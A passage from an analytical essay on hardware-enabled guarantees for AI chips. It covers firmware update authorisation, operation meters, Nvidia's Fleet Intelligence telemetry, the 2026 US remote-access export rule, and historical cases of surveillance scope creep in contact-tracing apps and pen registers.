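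In *flexHEG*, a talk on the concept, Dalrymple (2025) set a stricter standard, that the owner should be able to trust that nobody will use the device for covert surveillance "regardless of any future updates to its firmware". Dalrymple also wanted the core functions to work behind a data diode, a connection that physically carries data in only one direction, so that they could receive new rules but send nothing out. This is architectural protection applied to the output instead of the sensor, and no update could undo it. But the diode suits only a data centre that is otherwise sealed. A company that runs a chatbot has to send out answers, and in a FlexHEG design those answers pass through the guarantee processor.

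An update might also apply to work that finished before the update was proposed. Petrie and Aarne want each device to have room for months of logs, and suggest running improved detection software over old logs to find violations that earlier versions missed. This could deter cheating, since nobody knows what a later version will catch. It also means that a new rule about content could apply to months of past work.

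### Who can change the code

Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for approving a firmware update. The device stores a list of n authorised signers, their public keys, and the number of signatures required, k. When new firmware arrives, the device computes its hash and checks the attached signatures against that hash. It ignores signatures from anyone not on the list and counts each signer once. It accepts the firmware once it has found k valid signatures.

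The number of signatures required could depend on the change. For example, replacing the whole system might need a supermajority, while a smaller majority could adjust a parameter within a set range. An update could also change the list of signers or the thresholds for later updates. Dalrymple values this because it would let a scheme start with one or a few governments and admit others later without new hardware.

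The same flexibility can defeat a high threshold. Suppose new code needs signatures from four of five signers, but changing the list of signers needs only three. Three signers could replace the other two with allies, then approve any code they liked. The four-signature requirement protects the minority only if changes to the list and to the thresholds also need at least four signatures.

Chip owners are safest from new rules if every signer must approve an update, and safest from losing a licence if any one of many issuers can renew it. The basic design in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) tries to provide both protections. All the approvers must sign new rules. Each version expires after a period such as three months, but a majority of approvers, or perhaps just one, can extend it. If extensions also required every signature,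 a single approver could shut down every device by refusing to sign.

Easy extensions create a new way to cheat, because a government could publicly approve stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a secure device that numbers everything it signs, so that two conflicting versions could not be valid at once. They leave the details to further research.

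Updates also have no effect until owners install them. If a FlexHEG device only produces evidence, installation can be voluntary, because each certificate identifies the rules that the device checked. If the rules are binding, owners need a stronger reason to update. Petrie and Aarne propose licences that specify a minimum firmware version, so a chip with older firmware would stop working. With three-month licences, an owner could put off a new rule for up to three months. Dalrymple had much faster changes in mind, perhaps every ten minutes, so that governments could respond to an AI emergency.

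*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls rollback protection "a critical component" of firmware-based rules that change over time. This protection prevents a device from returning to an earlier firmware version, which stops owners from restoring a security flaw or escaping a new limit. It would also stop them from returning to a version that disclosed less, so they could reverse an expansion of what the chip discloses only if the update authority signed another update.

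### Safeguards against abusive updates

To keep governments from misusing a global system of this kind, Aarne and Petrie want any agreement to cover only genuine threats to international security. Participating states could write protections into their laws or constitutions, and the enforcement features would go only into specialised AI chips, not personal devices.

The main technical safeguard proposed is consensus among the approvers. These would probably be major states or blocs, and each could veto a rule aimed at it. Requiring consensus would slow decisions and make rules no stricter than the most risk-tolerant approver will accept. The veto would do little to protect a cloud provider or its customers, since all the approvers might welcome a rule that helped them identify those customers.

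Dalrymple's original concept had a stronger safeguard. The rules would permanently restrict later ones, so that no update could require a device to report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions probably could not do this. Someone would have to invent a formal language for rules and use it to define terms such as "phoning home" exactly. A bottom layer of firmware would have to enforce those definitions and be correct from the start, since nobody could update it. The people who set the rules might also decline to limit their own power.

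A permanent set of allowed uses raises the same problem. Petrie and Aarne warn that nobody could fix a security flaw in it unless the chips' owners cooperated.

Petrie and colleagues therefore think the best way to honour the original idea is to use the devices mainly for verification, with no forced updates. Owners would know what they were proving and could refuse an unlawful demand without the chip shutting down. An update could not silently or automatically increase what they disclose. This approach would protect much less against a new statute, because a government could compel owners to provide the proof, as Petrie and colleagues acknowledge. The guarantee processor would still have access to whatever the statute required.

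### The delay that fixed hardware buys

If a feature needs new silicon, Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding it to all the leading chip designs might take one to four years. After the new generation launches, it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips were no longer useful for frontier AI development, so the whole process would take 3.7 to 7.9 years.

They present this delay as an obstacle to introducing FlexHEG, but it benefits anyone who wants a mechanism to stay narrow. If manufacturers began work in January 2027 on a sensor that could read memory, chips without it would remain useful at the frontier until between late 2030 and late 2034. Opponents would have years to challenge the decision, and a new government might reverse it.

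The protection would weaken well before the last old chip became obsolete. Petrie and Aarne rely on Epoch AI's finding that the total computing power of Nvidia's installed chips doubles about every ten months. If that growth continued, every new chip had the sensor, and no old chips were retired, chips with the sensor would supply half the total within ten months of their launch and about 92% after three years. A company could keep its old chips, but it couldn't expand its computing power as fast as its rivals without buying new ones. If the industry grew more slowly, older chips would keep a large share of the total for longer.

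A manufacturer that leaves a sensor out of one chip could still add it to the next, and a legislature that accepted plain counters could require something broader on later models. Inspectors would also have to repeat their work for each generation. Gu and colleagues found signs that Nvidia moved security tasks, including part of the start-up process for the GPU System Processor, between processors when it went from Hopper to Blackwell. A map of which components can reach the memory may therefore be out of date when the next chip arrives.

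### Adjustable limits with fixed sensors

The main objection to fixed hardware is that AI changes faster than chips do. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo on the proposal, says it is essential for decision-makers to have "maximum flexibility" without retooling the hardware. It therefore calls for a general-purpose processor that can use many kinds of information about the code and its context.

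The US controls on interconnect speed support this objection. When officials dropped the speed criterion after a year, the A800's speed cap no longer mattered under the rules, but its buyers still had the slower links.

Mistakes can be just as permanent. Baker and colleagues expect on-chip mechanisms to have exploitable flaws that nobody can repair without a major effort by governments and companies, which might include replacing millions of chips. They think the problem is worst for complex or changeable mechanisms. This favours a simple counter, though a flaw in its circuit would still be hard to fix.

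One compromise would fix the sensor in silicon and allow updates only to the limit it enforces. Petrie and Aarne's idea of adjusting a parameter within a set range is similar. Suppose a permanent circuit counts operations and compares the total with a stored number, which a signed message can replace. The message contains a number and no code, so a reviewer could check it without a formal definition of a backdoor. A regulator could lower the limit as training became more efficient. Whatever the limit, the counter alone could not enforce rules about content or customers.

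The design would need two more restrictions to prevent misuse. A limit of zero would turn the chip off, so the circuit should enforce a minimum. The limit should also be the same for every chip, since an authority that could set a different limit for each chip might use this to punish a provider for its choice of customers. But with a single limit, the authority could no longer disable smuggled chips.

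Regulators might also want to change how the meter counts. Chips can do arithmetic at several levels of precision, and developers may move to a level that the original rule undervalued. Let cᵢ be the number of operations of type i, and wᵢ the weight that the rule gives to each:

- Reported total = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₘcₘ

Changing the weights can reveal more about a chip's work without adding a sensor. If the regulator sets every weight except one to zero, the meter reports the exact count for that type of operation. Repeating this for each type would reveal the whole mix of operations, which might help identify the kind of work. A safer meter would apply the weights as the chip performs each operation, keep only the combined total, and allow new weights perhaps once a year, so the regulator could not query the same period twice with different weights.

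Aarne and Petrie consider another restriction, a ratchet that only lets rules become more permissive. Making updates voluntary would have much the same effect, because owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. The drawbacks are serious, because authorities could not tighten the rules in response to new evidence of danger or force owners to repair flaws in the original firmware. Authorities might therefore start with a very strict limit and add exceptions for approved kinds of work.

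Such a ratchet would not necessarily keep observation narrow. The device can exempt approved work only if it can identify that work, which an operation counter can't do. Owners might welcome an update that inspected their programs if it also let them run larger jobs. To keep the mechanism narrow, the ratchet would have to apply to what the device reads as well as to what it blocks.

Fixed sensors with adjustable limits suit rules about computing power, but not rules such as a perplexity limit. An authority that needs both could keep the counter and put the more intrusive checks in separate equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest separating verification hardware from AI chips for security, so that each can specialise in its own task. Engineers could repair, replace or add sensors to the separate equipment without waiting for a new generation of AI chips. An operator would probably notice added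 sensors, because somebody would have to bring the new equipment into the data centre.

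## US rules on chip location and cloud customers in 2025 and 2026

No secure operation counter is in large-scale use, so nobody can yet observe whether regulators would keep the scope of one narrow. The closest case is Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's software for monitoring AI chips, which went from optional to compulsory for some customers in less than a year. It runs on the server beside the chips and reads counters they already have, so it needed no new equipment in data centres. In the month that Nvidia made it compulsory for them, the US government introduced a rule on the customers of data centres around the world. The rule places duties on the companies that sell and operate chips, and doesn't require chips that can identify customers.

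### An optional maintenance tool

In December 2025 Nvidia presented the software as a way for data-centre operators to track power use, find overheating chips and spot failing parts. Customers would choose whether to install the agent, a small program that collects readings on each server and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service. The agent would be able to report a chip's settings but not change them, and Nvidia planned to publish its code. The company repeated its position from the kill-switch dispute that its chips contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

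Location was a minor feature of this announcement. Operators could view their chips by "compute zone", a group of machines in the same physical or cloud location. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* called the feature a possible deterrent to smuggling, but said an optional tool might do little to stop smugglers. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling.

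Nvidia released the service free to all data-centre customers in May 2026. By then it included attestation of each chip's firmware, with an Nvidia server returning a pass or fail. Nvidia offered this check only on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. On the older H100, the agent could collect telemetry but could not use this check to prove that the chip was genuine.

### What the agent collects

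Nvidia's *Configuration*, a page of the agent's manual, lists the components an operator can switch on or off. Nvidia's *Usage* describes the information that identifies each machine. The table groups these data and adds what an observer might learn from them.

| Kind of data | What the agent reads | What an observer might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chip activity | Utilisation, memory, power, temperature, clock speed and errors | How hard each chip is working, and perhaps whether it is training a model |
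| Links | The state of connections between chips and between servers | Whether work is spread across many machines |
| Server | Processor, memory and disk use, operating system and software libraries | How the operator has set up the machine |
| Identity | Machine ID, hardware, driver version and network interfaces | Which machine is reporting |
| Attestation | Signed measurements of the chip's firmware | Whether the chip is genuine and runs approved firmware |

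Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence agent doesn't collect model weights, training data or users' messages. Nvidia says it "only collects machine telemetry and state data", and customers can check this by reading the code or saving a sample of the output. But the agent collects far more than an aggregate meter would. Researchers have used similar counters, read once a second, to distinguish training from inference. Fleet Intelligence normally checks its components and exports the results once a minute, but an operator can shorten both intervals to as little as one second, which would produce 60 times as many readings from the same sensors.

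Unlike these measurements, a machine's location comes from the operator, according to the manual. The operator can type in an optional label, called a compute zone, and later change or erase it. If the operator leaves it blank, the dashboard shows the machine as "Unassigned", according to Nvidia. Attestation does not reveal location either, because a genuine chip with approved firmware gives the same result in Singapore and Shanghai. Nvidia's servers might estimate a machine's location from its internet address or response time, but the company has not explained how it will verify location for export audits.

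### Process data behind a default setting

The code also shows that software that collects machine data may need only a small change to collect information about particular jobs. pkg.go.dev's *processes* (2025), documentation for the open-source project on which Nvidia built its agent, describes a component that tracks the processes (running programs) on each chip. Nvidia's *Releases*, the agent's public change log, records that version 1.3.0 disabled this component by default.

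The log entry records a change to a default setting rather than a deletion. pkg.go.dev's *registry* (2026) shows that an earlier version of the agent's code gives every component a setting called "EnabledByDefault". In version 1.3.0, only a default setting seems to have kept the agent from collecting process data. The manual does not list the process tracker among the components that operators can select, so switching it on might take a small change to the code instead of a command, but neither would require a new sensor.

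Process data can be limited. The *nvmlProcessInfo_t* section of Nvidia's driver manual lists an ID number for each process and the amount of chip memory it uses, neither of which names a customer. But someone with administrator access to the server can often use the ID number to look up the program and the account that started it. That may be enough to identify the tenant if the provider gives each tenant a separate account.

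Nvidia's change made the agent collect less, which is good news for anyone worried about scope expansion. But this protection depends on Nvidia's policy, because the chip and its driver can still supply the data and the next release could reverse the default. The code is public, so outsiders would have a good chance of noticing a reversal.

### Customer checks before November 2026

US export controls long applied to selling a chip but generally not to renting time on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers these controls, said in a January 2009 opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was outside its export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014. Wiley, a US law firm, concludes in its alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that data centres could therefore give remote access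 to customers in countries where the chips would have needed an export licence.

The US added customer checks to its chip export rules in January 2026, when it relaxed them. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of licence applications to send certain chips to China and Macau, which the agency had previously presumed it would refuse. In return for allowing more sales, the government made buyers supervise the chips' users. The conditions in the Federal Register included "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" at the company receiving the chips, to stop prohibited parties from using them remotely.

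### The remote-access rule

On 19 November 2026 BIS brought a much broader customer rule into force. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China, and the rule treats Hong Kong as part of China.

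"Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot safely avoid the rule by not asking questions. The rule also applies after a chip's first sale. If a data centre in Germany bought its chips for local customers and later rented enough of them to a Chinese company, the change of use could require a licence, even if the current owner had no part in the original export.

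Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they must stop or "face future export restrictions". BIS can enforce this without being able to switch off chips, because a data centre that can't get new ones will soon fall behind its competitors.

The same rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for certain US-owned buyers. It also formally removes most of a January 2025 rule that the government had already stopped enforcing, including an export category for AI model weights. That category controlled a kind of content, so removing it narrowed US chip policy in one respect.

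### What 12,000,000 TPP means

Computing power counts as significant when it exceeds 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of a chip's capacity:

- TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation
- For an H100: 989 × 16 = 15,824
- Chips needed to reach the threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758.3

So 758 H100s, with a combined 11,994,592 TPP, are just below the threshold, and adding one more would exceed it. At the speeds assumed in the earlier training example, 758 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule can therefore apply to customers far smaller than the companies that train the largest models.

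The threshold is an aggregate quantity, but applying it requires information that an aggregate meter does not record. Suppose a data centre in Germany has 2,000 H100s, totalling 31,648,000 TPP. The table shows five ways it might rent out some of them, assuming customers from unlisted countries rent the rest.

| Who rents the chips | TPP rented to companies from listed countries | Above the threshold? |
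|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company rents 700 | 11,076,800 | No |
| A Chinese company rents 800 | 12,659,200 | Yes |
| A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company rents 800 | 12,659,200 | Yes |
| A French company rents 800 | 0 | No |
| Two unrelated Chinese companies rent 400 each | 12,659,200 | Yes, if the rule adds customers together |

The data centre's operation counters could show similar totals in every row, so by the enforceability test, a device that reads only totals cannot apply the rule. Applying the rule requires knowing who rents each block of chips, where that company is headquartered and who ultimately owns it.

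The last row is uncertain because the two law firms describe the threshold differently. Morrison Foerster refers to computing power provided to "companies" from the listed countries, which suggests adding up what all of them receive, while Wiley's summary refers to "an entity". If the threshold applies to the combined total, an operator has to classify even its small tenants, because several of them together might exceed it.

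Operators must also add up capacity across "linked data centers", which are sites that share resources and balance work as a single system. An operator with several sites therefore needs a record of how they work together as well as a list of tenants. Morrison Foerster suggests that such operators consider keeping computing for customers from listed countries separate from computing for everyone else.

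That separation would make aggregate readings more revealing. If an operator moved all its Chinese tenants into one building, that building's total would cover only their activity. A meter could then help enforce a rule based on who the customer is, which it couldn't do while the tenants were mixed with others.

### From optional to compulsory

On 30 November, eleven days after the rule took effect, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (specialist companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia now described the software, which covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, as a tool for proving the identity and location of chips in BIS audits. The company also said it would keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery and promised to apply the remote-access rule worldwide.

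*Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that described the changes as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. The timing suggests political pressure, since Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was about to face questions in Congress about how the company's most advanced chips had reached China.

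The main change on 30 November was that some operators could no longer choose whether to run the agent. The announcement does not mention new sensors or any change to the chips. The agent's software had changed earlier in the year, and the change log for version 1.3.0 lists support for two older generations of chip, new code for sending inventory and attestation data, and the disabled process tracker. These updates extended the agent to more machines and refined its reports, but did not let the hardware measure anything new.

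It is less clear what neoclouds must now report. In the optional version of the tool, an operator can disable individual components, leave performance readings out of exports or disconnect a machine from the service. A compulsory version cannot allow all of these choices. The inventory, the attestation result and some evidence of location would probably be enough for an audit of identity and location. The manual has separate switches for performance metrics, events and health checks, so Nvidia could ask for only what the audit needs. If it insists on the default settings, neoclouds will also send readings on how busy their chips are and how much power they use.

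Nvidia can impose this condition without a licence lock because neoclouds need its chips. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a US reseller with a regional base in Malaysia. He told Martin that his company would gladly promise to use the software if that helped customers get approval for chips. He was less happy about the new licence requirements, which add more checks for customers who have already passed screening, and he worried about "vilifying an entire region".

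### How a location check works

Nvidia's mandate overlaps with the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. According to Newsroom America, the bill as drafted would allow several kinds of evidence of a chip's location, including inspections of data centres, statements by companies and location signals based on "pings", which are short messages that prompt a machine to reply. The bill was still pending in the Senate in mid-November 2026.

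A ping-based check measures how long a chip takes to answer a server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways:

- Maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × response time ÷ 2

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds can be at most about 500 kilometres away. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take roughly 20 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed up the signal. The chip signs the reply with its secret key, so a different machine in Singapore can't answer for it unless someone has extracted the key.

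Cables rarely run in straight lines, and network equipment adds delays. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the chip's possible distance. A chip that really is in Singapore but has a slow connection might take 25 milliseconds to reply, and the check could not then rule out China. Even a fast reply usually narrows the location only to a region, so it would not distinguish Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city just across the water.

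CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) compared ways of checking location by their accuracy, security, verifiability and repeatability. It rated a central ping system, with physical inspections to follow up on suspicious results, as the most robust feasible approach, ahead of inventory-management tools and video inspections. CSET expects that such a system could, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. It also warns of "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. Ping results are therefore more useful for deciding where to send inspectors than for proving that someone broke the law.

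If Fleet Intelligence relies on the compute zones operators type in, it is closer to an inventory tool than to the ping system CSET preferred. CSET also recommends that a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest, but Nvidia runs Fleet Intelligence itself and sells chips to the companies it is checking.

A central system needs a record of where each chip is supposed to be, even after the chip has changed owners several times. This record identifies owners but not necessarily the customers who rent from them. A chip that is really in Malaysia will pass a location check even while a company in Beijing uses it over the internet. The remote-access rule addresses this situation, and better location measurements would not help enforce it.

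### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. It called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's staff had taken a different view in private. According to Newsroom America's summary of his interview with MIT Technology Review, Foster recalled their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account, so the claim rests on Foster's memory. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia decided to require a location tool. That makes Foster's account more believable but does not settle the dispute, because software that reports an operator's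 label is much easier to build than a check that can withstand a determined smuggler.

Foster also plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced AI chips. If the chips enforced the licences, Congress would be adding a licence lock within two years of first considering location checks. A licence enforced only by law would give the government less immediate control, though it could include the same conditions about customers.

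### Old purpose or wider scope

The remote-access rule can reasonably be seen as ordinary enforcement. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies from using data centres in other countries to get around existing restrictions. The chip controls were meant to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies, and a company that rents 800 H100s gets about as much computing power as one that buys them. If the purpose was always to limit access to computing power, the new rule closes a gap in the controls. Checking a chip's location serves that purpose more directly, since a ban on exports to a country is hard to enforce if nobody can tell whether the chips have gone there.

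However, BIS had said since 2009 that cloud computing was outside its export rules. Companies built data centres and signed contracts on that basis, and Morrison Foerster calls some of the agency's new statements about the legality of past arrangements "contestable". Nvidia supports legislation to give the rule explicit statutory authority. Even if the purpose is old, a law about shipping goods now also governs whom a data centre can serve, which is a real expansion for providers that have to investigate their tenants' parent companies.

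BIS published the rule, explained its aim and invited comments until 19 January 2027, although the rule took effect before anyone could comment. Because this was done openly, the rule was not function creep in Koops's sense, which requires the change to be imperceptible. Limits on what a chip can observe would not have prevented the rule, because BIS used a threshold based on chips' published capacity and left exporters and operators to find out who the customers were.

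Fleet Intelligence is harder to explain as ordinary enforcement. Export audits may serve an old government purpose, but Nvidia introduced the software to help customers maintain their equipment. Using it for compulsory audits expands its scope, even though Nvidia announced the change openly and reporters had predicted it a year earlier. The change required no new sensors because the original tool already handled each machine's identity and had a place to record its location. A counter that reported only anonymous totals would have been of little use to the auditors.

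So far, the software and the customer rule remain largely separate, since the audits Nvidia describes concern where chips are and the rule concerns who rents them. Neither announcement indicates that BIS will use telemetry to check tenants, but doing so could become tempting. Suppose a provider declares that a Chinese customer rents 700 H100s, just below the threshold, and an auditor suspects the true number is 800. Records of which chips were busy at the same time, or process data from the disabled component, might help settle the question, and the provider's servers could already produce both.

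## What happened to limited observation in contact tracing, phones and messaging

Chip meters are too new to show how officials would treat them over time, but several older systems were also designed to observe little. During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments issued phone apps that recorded who had been near whom, but not where. Telephone companies used a device that recorded dialled numbers but no speech. The messaging service Signal keeps almost no information about its users, and Apple offers phones and backups that it cannot unlock. Officials later wanted information that most of these designs did not provide. Their attempts to get it, and the results, are some evidence of what pressure a narrow chip meter could withstand.

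### Contact-tracing apps with and without a key to the names

Contact tracing offers the best comparison because apps with the same purpose ran at the same time on different designs.

Singapore released TraceTogether in March 2020. Phones with the app exchanged temporary codes over Bluetooth, and each phone kept a list of the codes it received. The app did not record locations, and the list stayed on the phone until health officials asked an infected person to upload it. But the government's server had issued the codes and held the key for turning them back into phone numbers, so officials could identify everyone on an uploaded list.

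Ministers had promised since at least mid-2020 that the data would be used only to trace Covid-19 contacts, as the Workers' Party (2021), an opposition party, reminded Parliament. In January 2021 the government disclosed that police could use the data in criminal investigations. This required no change to the app, because section 20 of the Criminal Procedure Code already let police order people to hand over things that an investigation needs. Singh (2021), the leader of the opposition, criticised the government in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures)(Amendment) Bill on Investigatory Exceptions to TraceTogether* for not realising that the section applied. Vivian Balakrishnan, one of the ministers who had given the assurances, said he had forgotten about the code.

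The government acknowledged its error, according to MLex's *Singapore to legislate limits on police access to Covid-19 contact tracing data* (2021), and brought in an urgent bill the next month. The resulting law lets police obtain the data only for seven categories of serious offence. The list from Smart Nation, the government's digital programme, includes kidnapping, serious sexual offences and drug trafficking that carries the death penalty. Officials who break the limit face up to two years in jail, the South China Morning Post reported in *Singapore limits police use of TraceTogether contact-tracing data*. Tan defended the exceptions for the government in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, giving members of Parliament examples for each category and asking whether they would really keep the information from the police.

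The law restricted police use of the data to serious crimes, which the Criminal Procedure Code had not done, but it still allowed more uses than ministers had promised. Singaporeans got a binding limit only after they had installed the app, relying on a promise that existing law did not support.

Germany's Luca app, made by a private company, replaced restaurants' paper guest lists. It logged each guest's name, address, phone number and length of stay, according to IAPP's *Police use COVID-19 tracking data to identify witnesses* (2022). The company encrypted these records so that it could not read them. Both the venue and the local health department had to cooperate to read them, and the department was supposed to request them only after an infection.

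On 29 November 2021 a man fell while leaving a restaurant in Mainz, and he died a few days later. Police looking for witnesses asked the health department to simulate an infection at the restaurant, and it did, according to reports cited by Murphy (2022) in *Germany's Covid tracing app data used illegally by police*. At least 21 guests then helped with the inquiry. Germany's infection-protection law already restricted data from the tracing app to contact tracing, and the prosecutors apologised. *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (DW, 2022) reports that politicians warned the affair would help groups opposed to all pandemic restrictions.

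Luca's encryption stopped the police from taking the records directly from the company, but it failed because the software could not check whether an infection was real. A licence lock likewise cannot check the issuer's reasons.

Germany's official Corona-Warn-App, released in June 2020, used a system that Apple and Google had built into their phones' software. Each phone generates a random daily key and derives a new identifier from it for every ten-minute interval. In simplified form:

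- Identifier for interval t = AES(K, t)
- where AES is a standard encryption method and K comes from the daily key through a one-way function

Nearby phones record these identifiers, which look random to anyone without the key. A person who tests positive can publish their daily keys for the past 14 days (16 bytes each, 224 in all). Every other phone downloads the keys, recomputes the 144 identifiers for each day and compares all 2,016 with those it has recorded. Because the comparison happens on the phone, the server receives no information about who met whom or who got a warning.

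The police could not have misused the Apple and Google system as they misused Luca, because nobody held a key linking its identifiers to names. The technology news site 9to5Mac attributed this protection to the lack of location tracking, but TraceTogether did not track locations either. From April 2021 the Corona-Warn-App let people check in at restaurants, which was Luca's main function, and phones still did the matching. Police who seized two phones might in principle have worked out that they had been close together, but they could not have obtained a restaurant's guest list.

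| App | What the design withheld | Later demand | Route | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceTogether | Locations, and contacts until someone uploaded them | Contact data for criminal investigations | A general police power to order production | A law allowing seven categories of use |
| Luca | Readable guest records, unless venue and health department cooperated | Names of possible witnesses | A reportedly simulated infection | At least 21 guests helped police, and prosecutors apologised |
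| Corona-Warn-App | Any central record of contacts | None publicly known | None | Nothing central to hand over |

Because the Corona-Warn-App withheld names, health departments could not use it to telephone an infected person's contacts. Many state rules also required restaurants to record who had visited. Thirteen of Germany's sixteen states bought licences for Luca, a broader app that ran alongside the Corona-Warn-App, which itself stayed narrow.

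The difference in outcomes might have other causes. Singapore stopped using TraceTogether in February 2023 and Germany ended the Corona-Warn-App's warnings that spring, so officials had little time to form habits around either app. But the police could obtain TraceTogether's data from the start, and the Mainz police used Luca within a year of its spread, so a short lifespan did not prevent police access to those apps. German police could also ask phone companies which phones had been near a place, so they may have had little need for the official app. Single incidents cannot show how often the police would have tried to get contact data, but they do show that the police cannot obtain a central contact record if nobody has one.

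### Pen registers and the price of seeming harmless

A pen register recorded the numbers dialled on a telephone by sensing changes in voltage on the line. It could not pick up speech or show whether anyone had answered. In 1976 the FBI obtained a court order to use pen registers on two telephones at a New York address where it suspected an illegal gambling business. The telephone company refused to lease the spare lines that the FBI needed to install the devices discreetly. It argued that a court could order such help only under the strict federal law on wiretaps.

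In *United States v. New York Telephone Co* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the company, holding that the wiretap law did not apply because pen registers do not acquire the contents of communications. "These devices do not hear sound," the majority wrote, and called them a "far lesser intrusion" than recording conversations. The Court also upheld the order to the company under the All Writs Act, which lets federal courts issue the orders they need to carry out their decisions. The help required was slight, the government would pay for it, and the company already used pen registers to check bills and detect fraud.

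So the device's limits became an argument for using it with fewer safeguards. In that case a judge had at least found probable cause, meaning good reason to suspect a crime. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court dropped even that requirement. Baltimore police suspected Michael Lee Smith of robbing a woman and then making threatening calls to her. Without a warrant or court order, they had the telephone company install a pen register, which recorded a call from Smith's home to the victim. The justices ruled five to three that this was not a search under the Fourth Amendment. They pointed to the device's "limited capabilities" and reasoned that callers knowingly give the telephone company the numbers they dial, and so accept the risk that it will pass them to the police.

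Smith also argued that he could expect the number he dialled to stay private, because the call was local and telephone companies usually kept no record of local calls. The Court replied that a company's decision not to keep a record made no constitutional difference, because it had the equipment and was "free to record". By that reasoning, when a company chooses not to collect information it could collect, its customers gain no legal protection, only practical protection that lasts as long as the company keeps to that choice.

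Justice Potter Stewart, dissenting, thought a list of dialled numbers could reveal "the most intimate details of a person's life". Justice Thurgood Marshall, who also dissented, pointed out that journalists and members of unpopular political groups may have good reasons to hide whom they call. He rejected the idea that people who share a fact with a company for one purpose give up any claim to keep it from others.

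Congress partly restored judicial control over pen registers in 1986. Under *Section 3123* of the U.S. Code as it then stood, courts had to approve a pen register if a government lawyer or investigator certified that the information was relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation. Judges did not weigh the evidence behind this claim, whereas a wiretap still required probable cause.

The Patriot Act, signed in October 2001, extended the category to the internet. According to the amendment notes in *18 U.S.C. Chapter 206*, Congress replaced wording about the numbers dialled on a telephone line with "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information", and applied it to electronic communications. An agency could now use a pen-register order to collect the addresses on someone's emails. The student paper *Smith Meets The Patriot* points out that the Act kept the standard of oversight well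 below that of a search warrant. Another section stated that the Act imposed no new technical duties on providers, so they did not have to rebuild their networks.

The new definition excludes the contents of communications, but contents and addresses are harder to separate than they were on a telephone line in 1976. A web address can show which article somebody read. Telephone callers also began to press buttons after a call had connected, to enter a bank account number or choose from a menu, and a pen register can capture those digits too. The U.S. Code (2024) requires agencies to use reasonably available technology that restricts what they record to routing information. But a surveillance-court order quoted in the U.S. government's *U.S. Notice Re Briefing Order* (2016) let agents record and decode all of the digits. The order barred them from using the non-routing digits in an investigation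 without the court's separate permission.

The U.S. government's *U.S. Opening Brief* (2016) defended collecting the digits, including contents, under the plain language of the pen-register law, and the court of review accepted the practice that April. In 1977 the device could not acquire contents at all, but by 2016 it could, and the protection was instead a rule about use that kept agents from exploiting them. This happened because callers had started sending contents over the part of the line that the device recorded, not because anyone had set out to build a broader instrument.

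The rulings clearly support the claim that a narrow instrument is easier to impose, because the Court relied on the pen register's limits both times. The evidence that a narrow instrument is then easier to extend is weaker. Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and might have widened surveillance whatever the law on pen registers had been. It had also extended the wiretap law to electronic communications in 1986, so broad instruments grow as well. Most of the strong safeguards on wiretaps carried over when their use was extended, whereas pen registers were extended with only weak ones.

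Courts can also stop an extension. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply *Smith*'s reasoning to a week of records showing where a mobile phone had been, and required a warrant. The decision came nearly 40 years after *Smith* and left the ruling on dialled numbers in place.

### Signal's short answers to subpoenas

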